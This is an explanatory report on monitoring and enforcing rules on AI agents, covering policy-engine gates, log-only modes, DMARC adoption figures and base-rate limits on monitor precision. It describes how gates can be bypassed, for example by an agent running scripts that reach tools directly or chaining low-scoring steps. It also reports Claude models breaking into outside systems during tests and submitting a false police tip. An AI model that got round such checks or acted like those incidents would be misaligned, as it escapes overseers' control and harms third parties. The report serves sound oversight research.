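# Whether monitoring of AI agents can become binding enforcement, and what makes it credible

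## AI agents and the ways they are monitored

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. For example, an agent can log in to a hotel's website and cancel a booking, where a chatbot would explain how to do it. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

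Definitions of "AI agent" vary. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less a human intervenes or specifies the method. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts a system as an agent if it has tools that let it run code, call other programs or send messages.

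An AI agent's mistakes take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually causes harm only if someone acts on it. An agent's mistakes often take effect faster than a human supervisor could react, and the person who set the task may learn of them late or never, which is why people are interested in monitoring agents.

### One action from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop runs a customer service agent with two tools, one that reads a record from the order database and one that sends an email. A clerk types, "Tell the customer with order 4417 when her replacement lamp will arrive."

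1. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, assembles a text from the shop's standing instructions, a description of the two tools and the clerk's request. It sends this text to the model, usually over the internet to the developer's computers.
2. The model returns a short plan (look up the order, then write to the customer) and a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the input is the order number.
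3. The scaffolding runs the database query and adds the result to the text. Nothing outside the shop has changed yet.
4. The model receives the longer text and returns a second tool call, with an address, a subject line and the body of an email.
5. The scaffolding hands the email to the shop's mail service, and it goes out.

The model produces only text. Nothing outside it changes until the fifth step, when ordinary software carries out what the text specifies. The last chance to stop the email is a check just before that step. A check that every proposed action must pass is called a gate. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, a Claude model classified 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible.

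Suppose the shop forbids the agent to promise a refund that no employee has approved. The order record shows that the lamp is out of stock, and the model drafts an email apologising to the customer and promising her money back. Nothing in the five steps stops that email. If the shop stores a record of the steps, called a trace, the forbidden promise will be in it.

### Who is involved

The developer is the company that trained the model. The shop is the operator, which runs the agent for its own purposes and can switch the agent's monitoring on or off. The clerk is the user, who gives the instructions. The customer is an affected third party because the email affects her but she neither runs the agent nor instructed it. A monitor is the software or person that watches what the agent does. An overseer is a body that checks the shop or the developer, such as a regulator, an auditor or an outside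 evaluator. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, develops Claude and also operates Claude agents for its own work.

Each party sees a different part of the action. The shop can see the whole task if it chooses to look. The developer receives every request to the model, but Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link an agent's requests into one session, and that it could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated. The mail service sees the finished email. The customer sees the least and may not learn that an AI system wrote to her. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents in their index.

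Third parties may not know that an AI agent has acted on their systems until its developer tells them, as happened in Philadelphia in 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, the model submitted a form on a police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further. The only filter known to have caught the false tip was therefore at the receiving end. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists the submission of sensitive forms among four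 kinds of unintended action on real websites and systems, and judges that the cases it has found had minimal impact.

### Watching the agent and overseeing the company

People often use "AI monitoring" for two activities that need different evidence. The first is monitoring an agent, such as checking whether a shop's agent promised an unapproved refund in an email. The agent's trace is usually enough to answer that. The second is overseeing the shop, which means checking whether it really runs the monitor it advertises, whether anyone reads the warnings, and whether customers hear about mistakes. This requires access to settings, internal messages and interviews with staff. Even an excellent monitor gives outsiders little assurance if the shop can turn it off unnoticed, and the monitor may be poor even if the shop is honest.

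After a series of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for further cases. This was monitoring of agents, though long after the event. Anthropic also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This investigation is scrutiny of Anthropic itself, on terms it agreed to.

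### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from Chan and colleagues, who define "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assess three measures for obtaining it. They write mainly about agents that a "deployer" runs and serves to users, because a deployer can already see all of the system's inputs and outputs. In the shop's case, two companies share that role, since the developer serves the model and the shop runs the agent.

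An agent identifier is a marker in an agent's output that shows an AI agent is involved, such as a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to a website. The deployer attaches it, and whoever deals with the agent receives it, such as a customer, a mail service or a bank. The least intrusive identifiers show only that some agent took part. A more specific identifier points to a particular agent and can come with an "agent card" that lists test results for the underlying system, the tools the agent can use, the goals its user set and the user's identity. Such a card would let a regulator trace a scam from a bank transfer back to the responsible company, but it would also give the bank a good deal of information about the user.

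Real-time monitoring examines an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or a tool provider can flag or stop an action. Software has to do most of this work because of the speed and volume of the activity. The method suits clear rules, such as limits on permissions, spending caps or a ban on leaking sensitive data, because decisions must be immediate. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of payments above a certain amount, which a monitor could send to the user for review. Some problems are visible only across many agents. For example, closely correlated price movements among dozens of agents may point to collusion, even though a single agent raising a price is unremarkable.

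A real-time monitor can read everything without storing any of it, which Chan and colleagues consider somewhat important. They compare it to a messaging service whose filter deletes abusive messages without storing anyone's chats. Several cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, provided that automatic checks for abuse continued, although Google's "no logging" option kept logs for 72 hours.

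Activity logs are stored records that can include an agent's inputs and outputs, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes to its memory. The deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's log shows what the agent did to the tool. Logs are used to investigate incidents and to detect harms that build up slowly. In the paper's example, an agent recruits staff for a company over several years, and a bias might become visible only across hundreds of decisions. Detecting it requires keeping the logs for a long time, perhaps well after the agent is no longer in use.

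Logs are potentially the most intrusive of the three measures, because an agent's log contains whatever the agent read. The shop's logs would include customers' addresses and complaints. The paper suggests limiting access, for example by releasing summary statistics for most purposes and identifiable records only to those who show a compelling need. It also treats privacy and the concentration of power as serious objections to all three measures, and does not call for their immediate adoption.

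The scheme is weaker when no deployer runs the agent for the user. Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own hardware, with whatever monitoring they like or none. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers for proof of monitoring, and that banks could turn away agents that lack an identifier. An agent that operates a website the way a person would might get past the bank's check.

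### Practice in 2026

The index by Staufer and colleagues gives the broadest picture of how far companies had taken up such measures by the end of 2025.

| Measure | What public documents showed | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Stable identifying text and internet addresses that a website can verify | 7 |
| Identifiers | Traffic that explicitly imitates an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
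| Identifiers | A cryptographic signature on every request | 1 |
| Monitoring | No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Stopping | A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Logs | Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Logs | Summaries of reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |

The researchers read documentation and did not test the products, so a gap may mean only that a company published nothing on the subject. They wrote to all the companies but received substantive comments on only four agents. Even so, the counts suggest that a business in the shop's position has to arrange much of its own monitoring, even though it cannot inspect the model. HubSpot's platform for building business agents requires human approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The platform's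 provider cannot foresee every use of these agents.

Much technical work has gone into identifiers for AI agents. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, supports a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which the sender signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a published key. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes adding signed lines to each request that name the agent and the user it represents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a Google Cloud service that ties an agent's identity to the computing environment it runs in, so that a stolen credential is useless elsewhere. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of draft technical standards, counts monitoring and audit logging among the functions of identity management.

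Xu and Li (2026) note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a valid signature in these schemes proves who sent a request but not that a language model took part, since a simple script can use the same key. They propose testing for a language model with reading-comprehension puzzles, each a long passage with a question about the facts in it. Eight language models answered these with 96.5% accuracy. This limitation of signatures matters for a website that wants to keep out mass junk submissions. It probably matters less for accountability, since the shop's customer mainly needs to know which company the email came from.

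Some developers now routinely monitor AI agents in real time, but coverage is uneven. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort activity into permitted and prohibited) that already ran live on its released models to block prohibited cyber activity. In its own test environments, the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the break-ins, it added a classifier designed to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When this classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

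Users still do much of the monitoring. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action. Anthropic found that newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to replace advance approval with looser supervision, which may work well for code that can be tested before release, but interrupting an agent would not recall an email it had already sent.

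### Observation, monitoring and enforcement

If the shop stores a trace that contains the forbidden refund promise, it is observing the agent. It is monitoring the agent once a person or program compares that trace with the rule. Enforcement begins when the comparison has a consequence, such as the system holding back the email, the shop withdrawing the agent's permission to send mail, or a regulator fining the shop.

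A company can record what its AI agents do and still take months to notice a serious incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic had the transcript for months before finding the incident. Its first search for incidents of this kind covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed this one because it left out a set of relevant runs. Staff found those runs in August while assembling material for outside oversight by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident of similar severity.

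Enforcement can also happen without a lasting record. A filter might block the shop's email and store nothing. This protects the customer's privacy, but it leaves the clerk with no evidence if the filter was wrong and an overseer with nothing to inspect. Monitoring can also end in a report that nobody acts on. Chan and colleagues concede that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", since people an agent harms may understand exactly what it did and still lack the power to intervene.

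A rule is binding when the monitored party, whether the agent, its operator, its developer or the staff who use it, cannot ignore it without consequence. Can monitoring make the shop's refund rule binding? Should it, given that a system able to stop bad emails will also stop some good ones, and that somebody has to hold the power to stop them? What would make such a system credible, so that operators and staff expect a penalty for breaking the rule, and customers and regulators can rely on an overseer's word?

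## How a monitoring system comes to block actions

The shop needs a gate in front of the mail service to hold back the email with the forbidden refund. Operators can build one around a policy engine, a program that checks each proposed action against a set of rules. A policy is a rule written in a form the program can evaluate.

### What happens at a gate

With a gate in place, the lamp example ends differently.

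1. The model returns a tool call containing the customer's address and the text of the email. The scaffolding sends this to the policy engine instead of the mail service.
2. The policy engine reads four things: the agent's identity, the steps the agent has taken so far on this task, the proposed step with all its inputs, and a shared record of what the shop's other agents have done.
3. It evaluates every policy that applies and combines the results into one decision.
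4. If the decision is "allow", the email goes out. If it is "modify", the engine changes the action until it complies, for instance by cutting the sentence about the refund. "Deny" means that the email does not go out, and "escalate" means that it waits for a person, such as the clerk's manager.
5. The engine adds its decision to the trace.

These four outcomes come from *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a gate for robots that was tested in simulation. Modifying an action works best when its inputs are simple, as with a payment above a cap. It is riskier with prose, since an email may make little sense without the sentence that broke the rule.

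### The policy function

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the evaluation mathematically. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine. They write each policy as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent and Pᵢ is its path, the list of steps it has completed, each with its input and output. The agent proposes to take step s∗ next, and Σ is the state shared across all of the operator's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out s∗ would break policy j. The result of s∗ is not an input because the step has not happened yet.

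An operator will usually have many policies, so the engine combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The combined score is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, provided the policies are independent. If one policy returns 0.5 and another returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The operator chooses the scores at which the engine lets an action through, pauses it or blocks it. Blocking every action would minimize violations but also prevent any useful work. According to Kaptein and colleagues, the aim should be to get as much useful work as possible out of the agents while keeping the expected number of violations under a limit that the operator sets.

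When there are many policies, the formula can combine low scores into a high one. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, so the shop might block an email that no single policy would have blocked. The paper lists this as an open problem. In Kyvvu's engine, a score of 0.7 marks a more serious concern than 0.4, but the scores can't yet be read as probabilities because nobody has checked whether 70% of the actions that score 0.7 are violations. Checking this would take a large collection of traces in which people have marked the violations.

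Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor can then rerun a decision from the trace and get the same answer. But the shop would probably use a language model to decide whether an email promises a refund, and the model may judge the same email differently on another day. The paper handles this by treating the model's verdict as one more step in the path, which the policy then reads. The auditor can reproduce what the gate did with the verdict, though not necessarily the verdict itself.

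### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The path matters because some actions are harmful only in combination. The paper's main example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action is harmless on its own, but together they may leak confidential data.

Suppose the shop labels its order records 4 on a sensitivity scale that runs to 5. If the agent's proposed step sends something outside, one of the paper's policies returns the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has touched so far, divided by 5. Otherwise it returns 0.

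- The agent proposes to read order 4417. Nothing would leave the shop, so the policy returns 0. After the read, the engine records that the agent has touched data at level 4.
- The agent proposes an email to an outside address. The policy returns 4/5, or 0.8.
- If the agent had proposed the same email without reading anything first, the policy would have returned 0.

The shop's agent reads orders and writes to customers all day, so this policy would flag nearly all of its legitimate work. The shop would need a narrower policy, perhaps one that compares the recipient's address with the address in the order. The function can make this comparison because both addresses are among its inputs, but somebody has to think of the rule and write it. The refund rule similarly returns 1 if the draft promises a refund and no employee's approval appears in the path, and 0 otherwise.

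Some rules cannot be checked from one agent's full path alone. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm whose advisory and trading agents must not share information about pending deals. If the advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each may have stayed within its own permissions. The gate can catch the problem only because the shared state records which agent has read which data.

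Most of the usual controls cannot enforce rules of this kind:

- An instruction in the prompt, such as "never promise a refund without approval", makes the forbidden email less likely. Nothing stops the email if the model writes it anyway, whether by mistake or because a customer's message contained text designed to manipulate it.
- An access list states which tools an agent may use. This is real enforcement, but an agent that may both read the database and send email has everything it needs to leak data. In the paper's terms, an access list is a policy that ignores the path, the inputs and the shared state.
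- A content filter can find a card number in an email. It cannot tell that the agent has just read a confidential file.
- A log contains the whole sequence, but by the time anyone evaluates it the email has gone.

Human approval differs because a reviewer who sees the whole path could apply such a rule. Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as a step that a gate triggers, and the gate still needs a policy for when to request it and what to show the reviewer. If the shop's manager had to approve every email, she would probably stop reading them closely.

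### Checks that an agent can and cannot skip

Agents must also be unable to bypass the gate. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent itself calls the policy engine and could skip the call, and enforced if the engine sits between the agent and its tools, so that every action must pass through it before taking effect. In their view, only enforced compliance provides verifiable guarantees. Their paper describes agents calling Kyvvu's engine before each step, which meets their definition of enforcement only if the agents have no other way to reach their tools.

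Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their gate, assuming the robot is designed to accept commands only from the gate. In their simulations, every executed command had passed through the gate, but the system intercepted only 96.2% of unauthorised actions, so the gate wrongly approved the rest.

The design assumption is harder to satisfy for software agents that write and run their own code. If the shop's agent can run a script that contacts the mail service directly, it can send the email without going through the gate. A script can also bundle many actions into what the engine records as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues recommend limiting code execution or confining it to an environment that the gate controls. The shop could also keep the mail service's password inside the gate, so that a script could not log in by itself.

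Their framework also assumes that agents do not plan around the gate, for example by choosing steps that each score low but add up to something forbidden. The paper calls this assumption fragile. Anthropic has a classifier for attempts to escape a test environment, which suggests that at least one developer no longer relies on the assumption.

Enforced gates are now sold commercially, including one that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gate runs outside the agent's code, at a gateway that intercepts requests to tools and checks each one before allowing or denying it. Security staff can therefore change the rules without changing the agent. The gate denies any request that no policy permits, and a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. In an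 example from AWS, an agent may process a refund only if the amount is under $500. That rule applies to each request separately, so by itself it would allow ten refunds of $499 each.

Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, a guide from November 2026, describes guardrails in the company's Foundry platform that can check the user's request, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The operator chooses what happens when a check finds a problem.

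### A test of automatic enforcement

Few experiments have tested how well such systems work for groups of agents. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Pathak and Jain of Apple (2026), reports one such test. Telemetry is the stream of records that software emits as it runs. In this design, each agent's operations produce signed records of what kind of data was involved, how sensitive it is, which country's rules apply, and which agents have handled it. A policy engine checks these records against 25 policies, and a separate component acts on the result.

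The response can take five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine. Quarantine cuts the agent off from its tools, its messages and the network. The level depends on how serious the violation is and on how many violations the agent has recently been involved in:

level = the smaller of 4 and (base level + recent violations ÷ k, rounded down)

With k set to 2, a violation that would normally cause an alert (level 1) leads to redirection (level 3) once the agent has four recent violations. An agent that breaks rules in a rapid burst goes straight to quarantine, and only a human can release it. When Pathak and Jain replaced the intermediate levels with a plain choice between allowing and denying, false blocks rose from 1.1% to 8.9% of legitimate operations, because the system now refused borderline cases.

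In the main test, five agents handled orders containing the personal data of EU citizens. The researchers ran 500 operations ten times and planted 25 violations in each run, or 250 in total. Their system prevented 98.3% of the violations, all but about 4. A comparison system modelled on NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that checks each agent's inputs and outputs separately, prevented 78.8%, all but about 53.

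Pathak and Jain attribute the gap to violations that span several agents. An order agent passes a customer's data to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent hosted in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable, and only a record of the whole chain shows that the data has left the EU. This is the database-and-email problem with several agents. However, the comparison systems ran with default settings and had no access to the record of the chain. The 19.5-point gap therefore probably reflects the value of having that record more than the value of any particular way of enforcing rules.

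There are other reasons for caution about the 98.3% figure. The system acts on records of completed steps, typically 127 milliseconds after a step ends. This may be soon enough to stop data at the next handover, but an email could already have been sent, so the system reacts very quickly to steps rather than checking them beforehand. A centralised gateway that did check requests before they went ahead took 340 milliseconds and prevented 89.4% of violations. The results also state that a dashboard with no automatic enforcement prevented 27.1% of violations, but it is unclear how it could have done so.

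The paper gives a higher figure, 99.7%, for 12,000 traces in which the researchers had not planted violations. About 37 violations escaped, which is 0.3% of 12,000, so the figure appears to count traces that contained no violation. That would make it far less impressive than it looks.

Pathak and Jain acknowledge that the planted violations were of four known types and occurred at a fixed rate, and that they don't know how the system would perform against an agent or attacker that adapts to it. The measurements with 25 and 50 agents used artificial loads without live language models.

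They did test attacks on the monitoring itself. The operator must choose whether the system denies an operation (fails closed) or lets it proceed (fails open) when it cannot verify a record. With forged records, failing open let 18.4% of attacks through and failing closed let through 1.3%, but failing closed also made the service 8.2% less available. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where the law demands guarantees. A shop might reasonably accept some of the risk to keep its orders moving.

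### What public documents show about stopping agents

Published descriptions of agents give much more detail about what the agents can do than about how anyone could stop them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents: 46 research papers and 17 pieces of technical documentation, engineering notes, governance frameworks and similar material. The study chose documents that described in some detail how agents work, so the sample is not representative. One researcher coded each document for a series of functions. A function counted as "present" only if the document gave explicit evidence of it in enough detail to recognise its role, and as "partial" if the document mentioned a mechanism without making clear how it worked as a control.

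| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (what the agent acts through) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability (a way to challenge an action) | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

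Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document. The coding rules were strict for the functions in the lower rows. A general statement that a human was "in the loop" counted as a checkpoint only if the timing and type of action were clear. Asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. The only clear case of contestability came from a general work on AI design, not from a description of an agent.

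The difference is much smaller if the "partial" column is counted, with 46 of the 63 documents mentioning some kind of checkpoint and 60 mentioning traces. Its size then depends on one person's judgement about where "partial" ends, since no second coder checked the results. The selection may also have favoured the top row, because a document had to describe at least one way in which software mediates an agent's actions to be included. Shi and DiFranzo did find the same pattern when they looked at research papers and other documents separately.

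The audit covers only public documents. A company may have excellent checkpoints that it never describes, and a checkpoint that looks good in a document may not work. The finding still matters to the shop's customers and to regulators, who often have little else to go on. They could learn from most of these documents that an agent leaves a trace, but not at what point somebody could have stopped it.

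### Reporting first, then blocking

Operators rarely switch on blocking all at once, because a bad rule can stop legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new policy in a flag-only mode and checking the results against representative traces before letting it block actions.

The practice of logging violations before blocking them is older than AI agents. SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, restricts what each program may do, such as which files it can open. In permissive mode it logs violations of its rules but lets the program continue, while in enforcing mode it blocks them. An administrator can run new rules in permissive mode, correct any that would have broken a legitimate program, and then switch to enforcing mode. The administrator can also leave one program in permissive mode while SELinux enforces the rules for everything else.

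The AWS gate for agents works much the same way. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that each policy can be set to active or log-only, and the whole engine can be set to enforce or only log. A log-only policy evaluates every real request without affecting it. The engine counts how often the policy would have changed the decision, and AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the policy can start blocking without disrupting current traffic.

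A log-only trial shows only how an agent behaves when nothing blocks it, and this limit matters more for AI agents than for ordinary programs. Once the gate blocks its email, the agent may look for another way to finish the task, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. The shop could therefore see no problems during a month in log-only mode and still see unexpected behavior on the first day of enforcement.

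The gate constrains the shop's agent but not the shop itself. The shop can return a policy to log-only at any time, and if it sets the whole engine to log-only, no policy can block anything.

### How many operators make the switch

There are no figures on how many operators of AI agents move from logging to blocking, but there are comparable figures for email. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain tell mail services how to handle messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. The owner can publish a policy of "none" to request no action, "quarantine" to ask mail services to treat messages that fail DMARC's checks as suspicious, or "reject" to ask them to refuse those messages. The owner can also ask for reports on which messages failed.

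The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), defines "monitoring mode" as a policy of "none" combined with receiving the reports, and "enforcement" as any stronger policy across the domain. Even "reject" is only a request, because receivers may decide how to handle a message. According to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*, the standard also lets a domain owner move to enforcement more gradually by adding a test flag, which asks receivers to treat "reject" as "quarantine" and "quarantine" as "none".

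Between a third and just over half of the domains that adopt DMARC stay at "none", the report-only policy that asks for no action. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (2026) reports an August 2026 scan of the 100,000 most popular domains, in which 58.1% of the domains observed published a DMARC policy. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), based on the same research, found 36.0% of the publishing domains at "none", 28.4% at "quarantine" and 35.6% at "reject". In a larger sample of 1.8 million domains, EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that 52.1% had a valid policy and 29.2% were at "none", or 56% of those with a policy. The share at "none" therefore seems to be higher among less popular domains.

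The share of domains that fully enforce their DMARC policy is not clearly growing. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC policy in July 2026. Only 46.9% fully enforced it, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. The most common policy, identical on 58,064 domains, was "none" with no address for reports. Berezin thinks people copied it to satisfy a checklist and never returned to it. Nobody receives reports for these domains, so they don't meet the standard's definition of monitoring mode. One man who runs a small mail server replied to Berezin that he had no time to process the reports and feared a stricter policy would make his delivery problems worse.

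Whether domains move from monitoring to enforcement seems to depend on what someone with power over them demands. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require a DMARC policy from bulk senders, but they accepted a policy of "none", which doesn't ask receivers to block anything. Berezin found that the requirement increased the number of policies but not the share that were enforced.

The US government asked for more in October 2017, when it issued CISA's *BOD 18-01*, a directive that gave federal agencies one year to reach "reject". According to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), the share of federal domains at "reject" rose from under 10% to at least 74% in that year. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* reports that 60.5% of 1,311 domains met the directive's requirements,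 which included a second email standard. Both companies sell email security. SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) reported that many agencies missed the deadline. There was no control group, but even the lower figure implies a much larger change than any in the general data.

Many of the federal domains that complied early were easy cases because they were set up to send no email, so blocking could not disrupt legitimate messages. Three months before the deadline, Fortra reported that such domains made up 66% of those in full compliance. If a regulator set a similar deadline for AI agents, operators might well start with the agents that do the least.

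## How accurate a monitor must be before it may block

Once a gate blocks actions instead of only logging them, a wrong flag on one of the shop's emails leaves a customer without an answer. An operator can decide how many wrong flags to accept based on how often its agents do something harmful, and on how much harm results from a wrong block and from a missed harmful action.

### Why most flags can be wrong

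A false block is an acceptable action that the monitor stops, and a miss is a harmful action that it lets through. Developers usually publish the share of acceptable actions blocked and the share of harmful actions missed. To judge how far to trust a single flag, an operator needs a different measure, precision, which is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful.

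Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

- It catches 90 harmful actions and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 actions, or about 5,000.
- It therefore raises about 5,090 flags, of which 90 are right. Its precision is about 1.8%.

For a base rate b, a catch rate r and a false-block rate f, the general formula is:

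precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

The monitor classifies 99.5% of actions correctly, but about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. If one action in 100 were harmful, 65% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A rule that agents break often, as the shop's refund rule might be, is therefore much easier to enforce automatically than a rule against rare disasters.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such figures, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the problem for software that searches computer records for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 100,000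 harmless records. Axelsson expected that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

Nobody has a reliable base rate for misbehavior by AI agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the most severe level. The moderate alerts amount to fewer than one session in 10,000, but that rate leaves out any misbehavior the monitor missed.

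Published tests often hide the problem because researchers fill their test sets with harmful cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that an attacker has hijacked or that behave abnormally. Such cases made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also built their own detectors, one of which scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of that detector's alerts would be right, and if they hijacked 0.1%, only 0.4% would be.

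*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that between 97% and 99% of a detector's flags were right on test data in which 87% of the agents' runs had failed. By the paper's calculation, 25% of flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be right if 1% did.

### When blocking is worthwhile

A monitor with low precision may still be worth using, because a miss can cost far more than a false block. Let p be the probability that a flagged action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and C the cost of blocking an acceptable action. Letting the action through costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

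p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a wrong block costs $50. If a harmful action costs $10,000, blocking is worthwhile when the monitor's precision is above about 0.5%. The monitor's precision is 1.8%, so blocking is worthwhile. It prevents $900,000 of harm a day and costs $250,000 in wrong blocks. If a harmful action costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 4.8%, and blocking is no longer worthwhile because it prevents $90,000 of harm a day and still costs $250,000.

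In the second case the flags can still be useful for review. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on filtering the documents that language models retrieve, uses the same threshold and adds the option of escalating a case, which has its own cost. With H at $1,000, letting a flagged action through costs about $18 on average and blocking it costs about $49. A review that costs less than $18 is better than either, provided the reviewer decides correctly and in time. But at two minutes each, the 5,090 reviews a day would take 170 hours.

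An operator can also lower the cost of a block. If a blocked agent tries another way and the retry costs $1, the threshold with H at $1,000 falls to 0.1% and blocking becomes worthwhile again. But C may be much higher than it looks, for example if staff respond to false blocks by switching the monitor off.

The calculation depends on a good estimate of H. With C at $50, this monitor breaks even when a harmful action costs about $2,800, so a company that can only place H between $1,000 and $10,000 can't use the formula to decide whether to block. Average harm is also hard to estimate when a few rare cases account for most of it. Suppose nine harmful actions in ten cost $100 and the tenth costs $40,000. The average is $4,090, which favours blocking. If the rare case costs $20,000 instead, the average is $2,090, which does not. The company may never have seen the rare case and so has little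 basis for choosing between the two figures. It may also leave out harm to its customers, and then it will block too little.

The probability is uncertain too, especially if a language model supplies it. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four language models how likely a code change was to fail its tests. Some prompts described the two possible mistakes as equally harmful. Others described accepting a bad change as ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, and gave the resulting threshold of 9.1%. The code and the evidence were the same, but the models' stated probabilities differed between the two versions by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. For three of the four models, this was clearly more than the variation when the same prompt was repeated.

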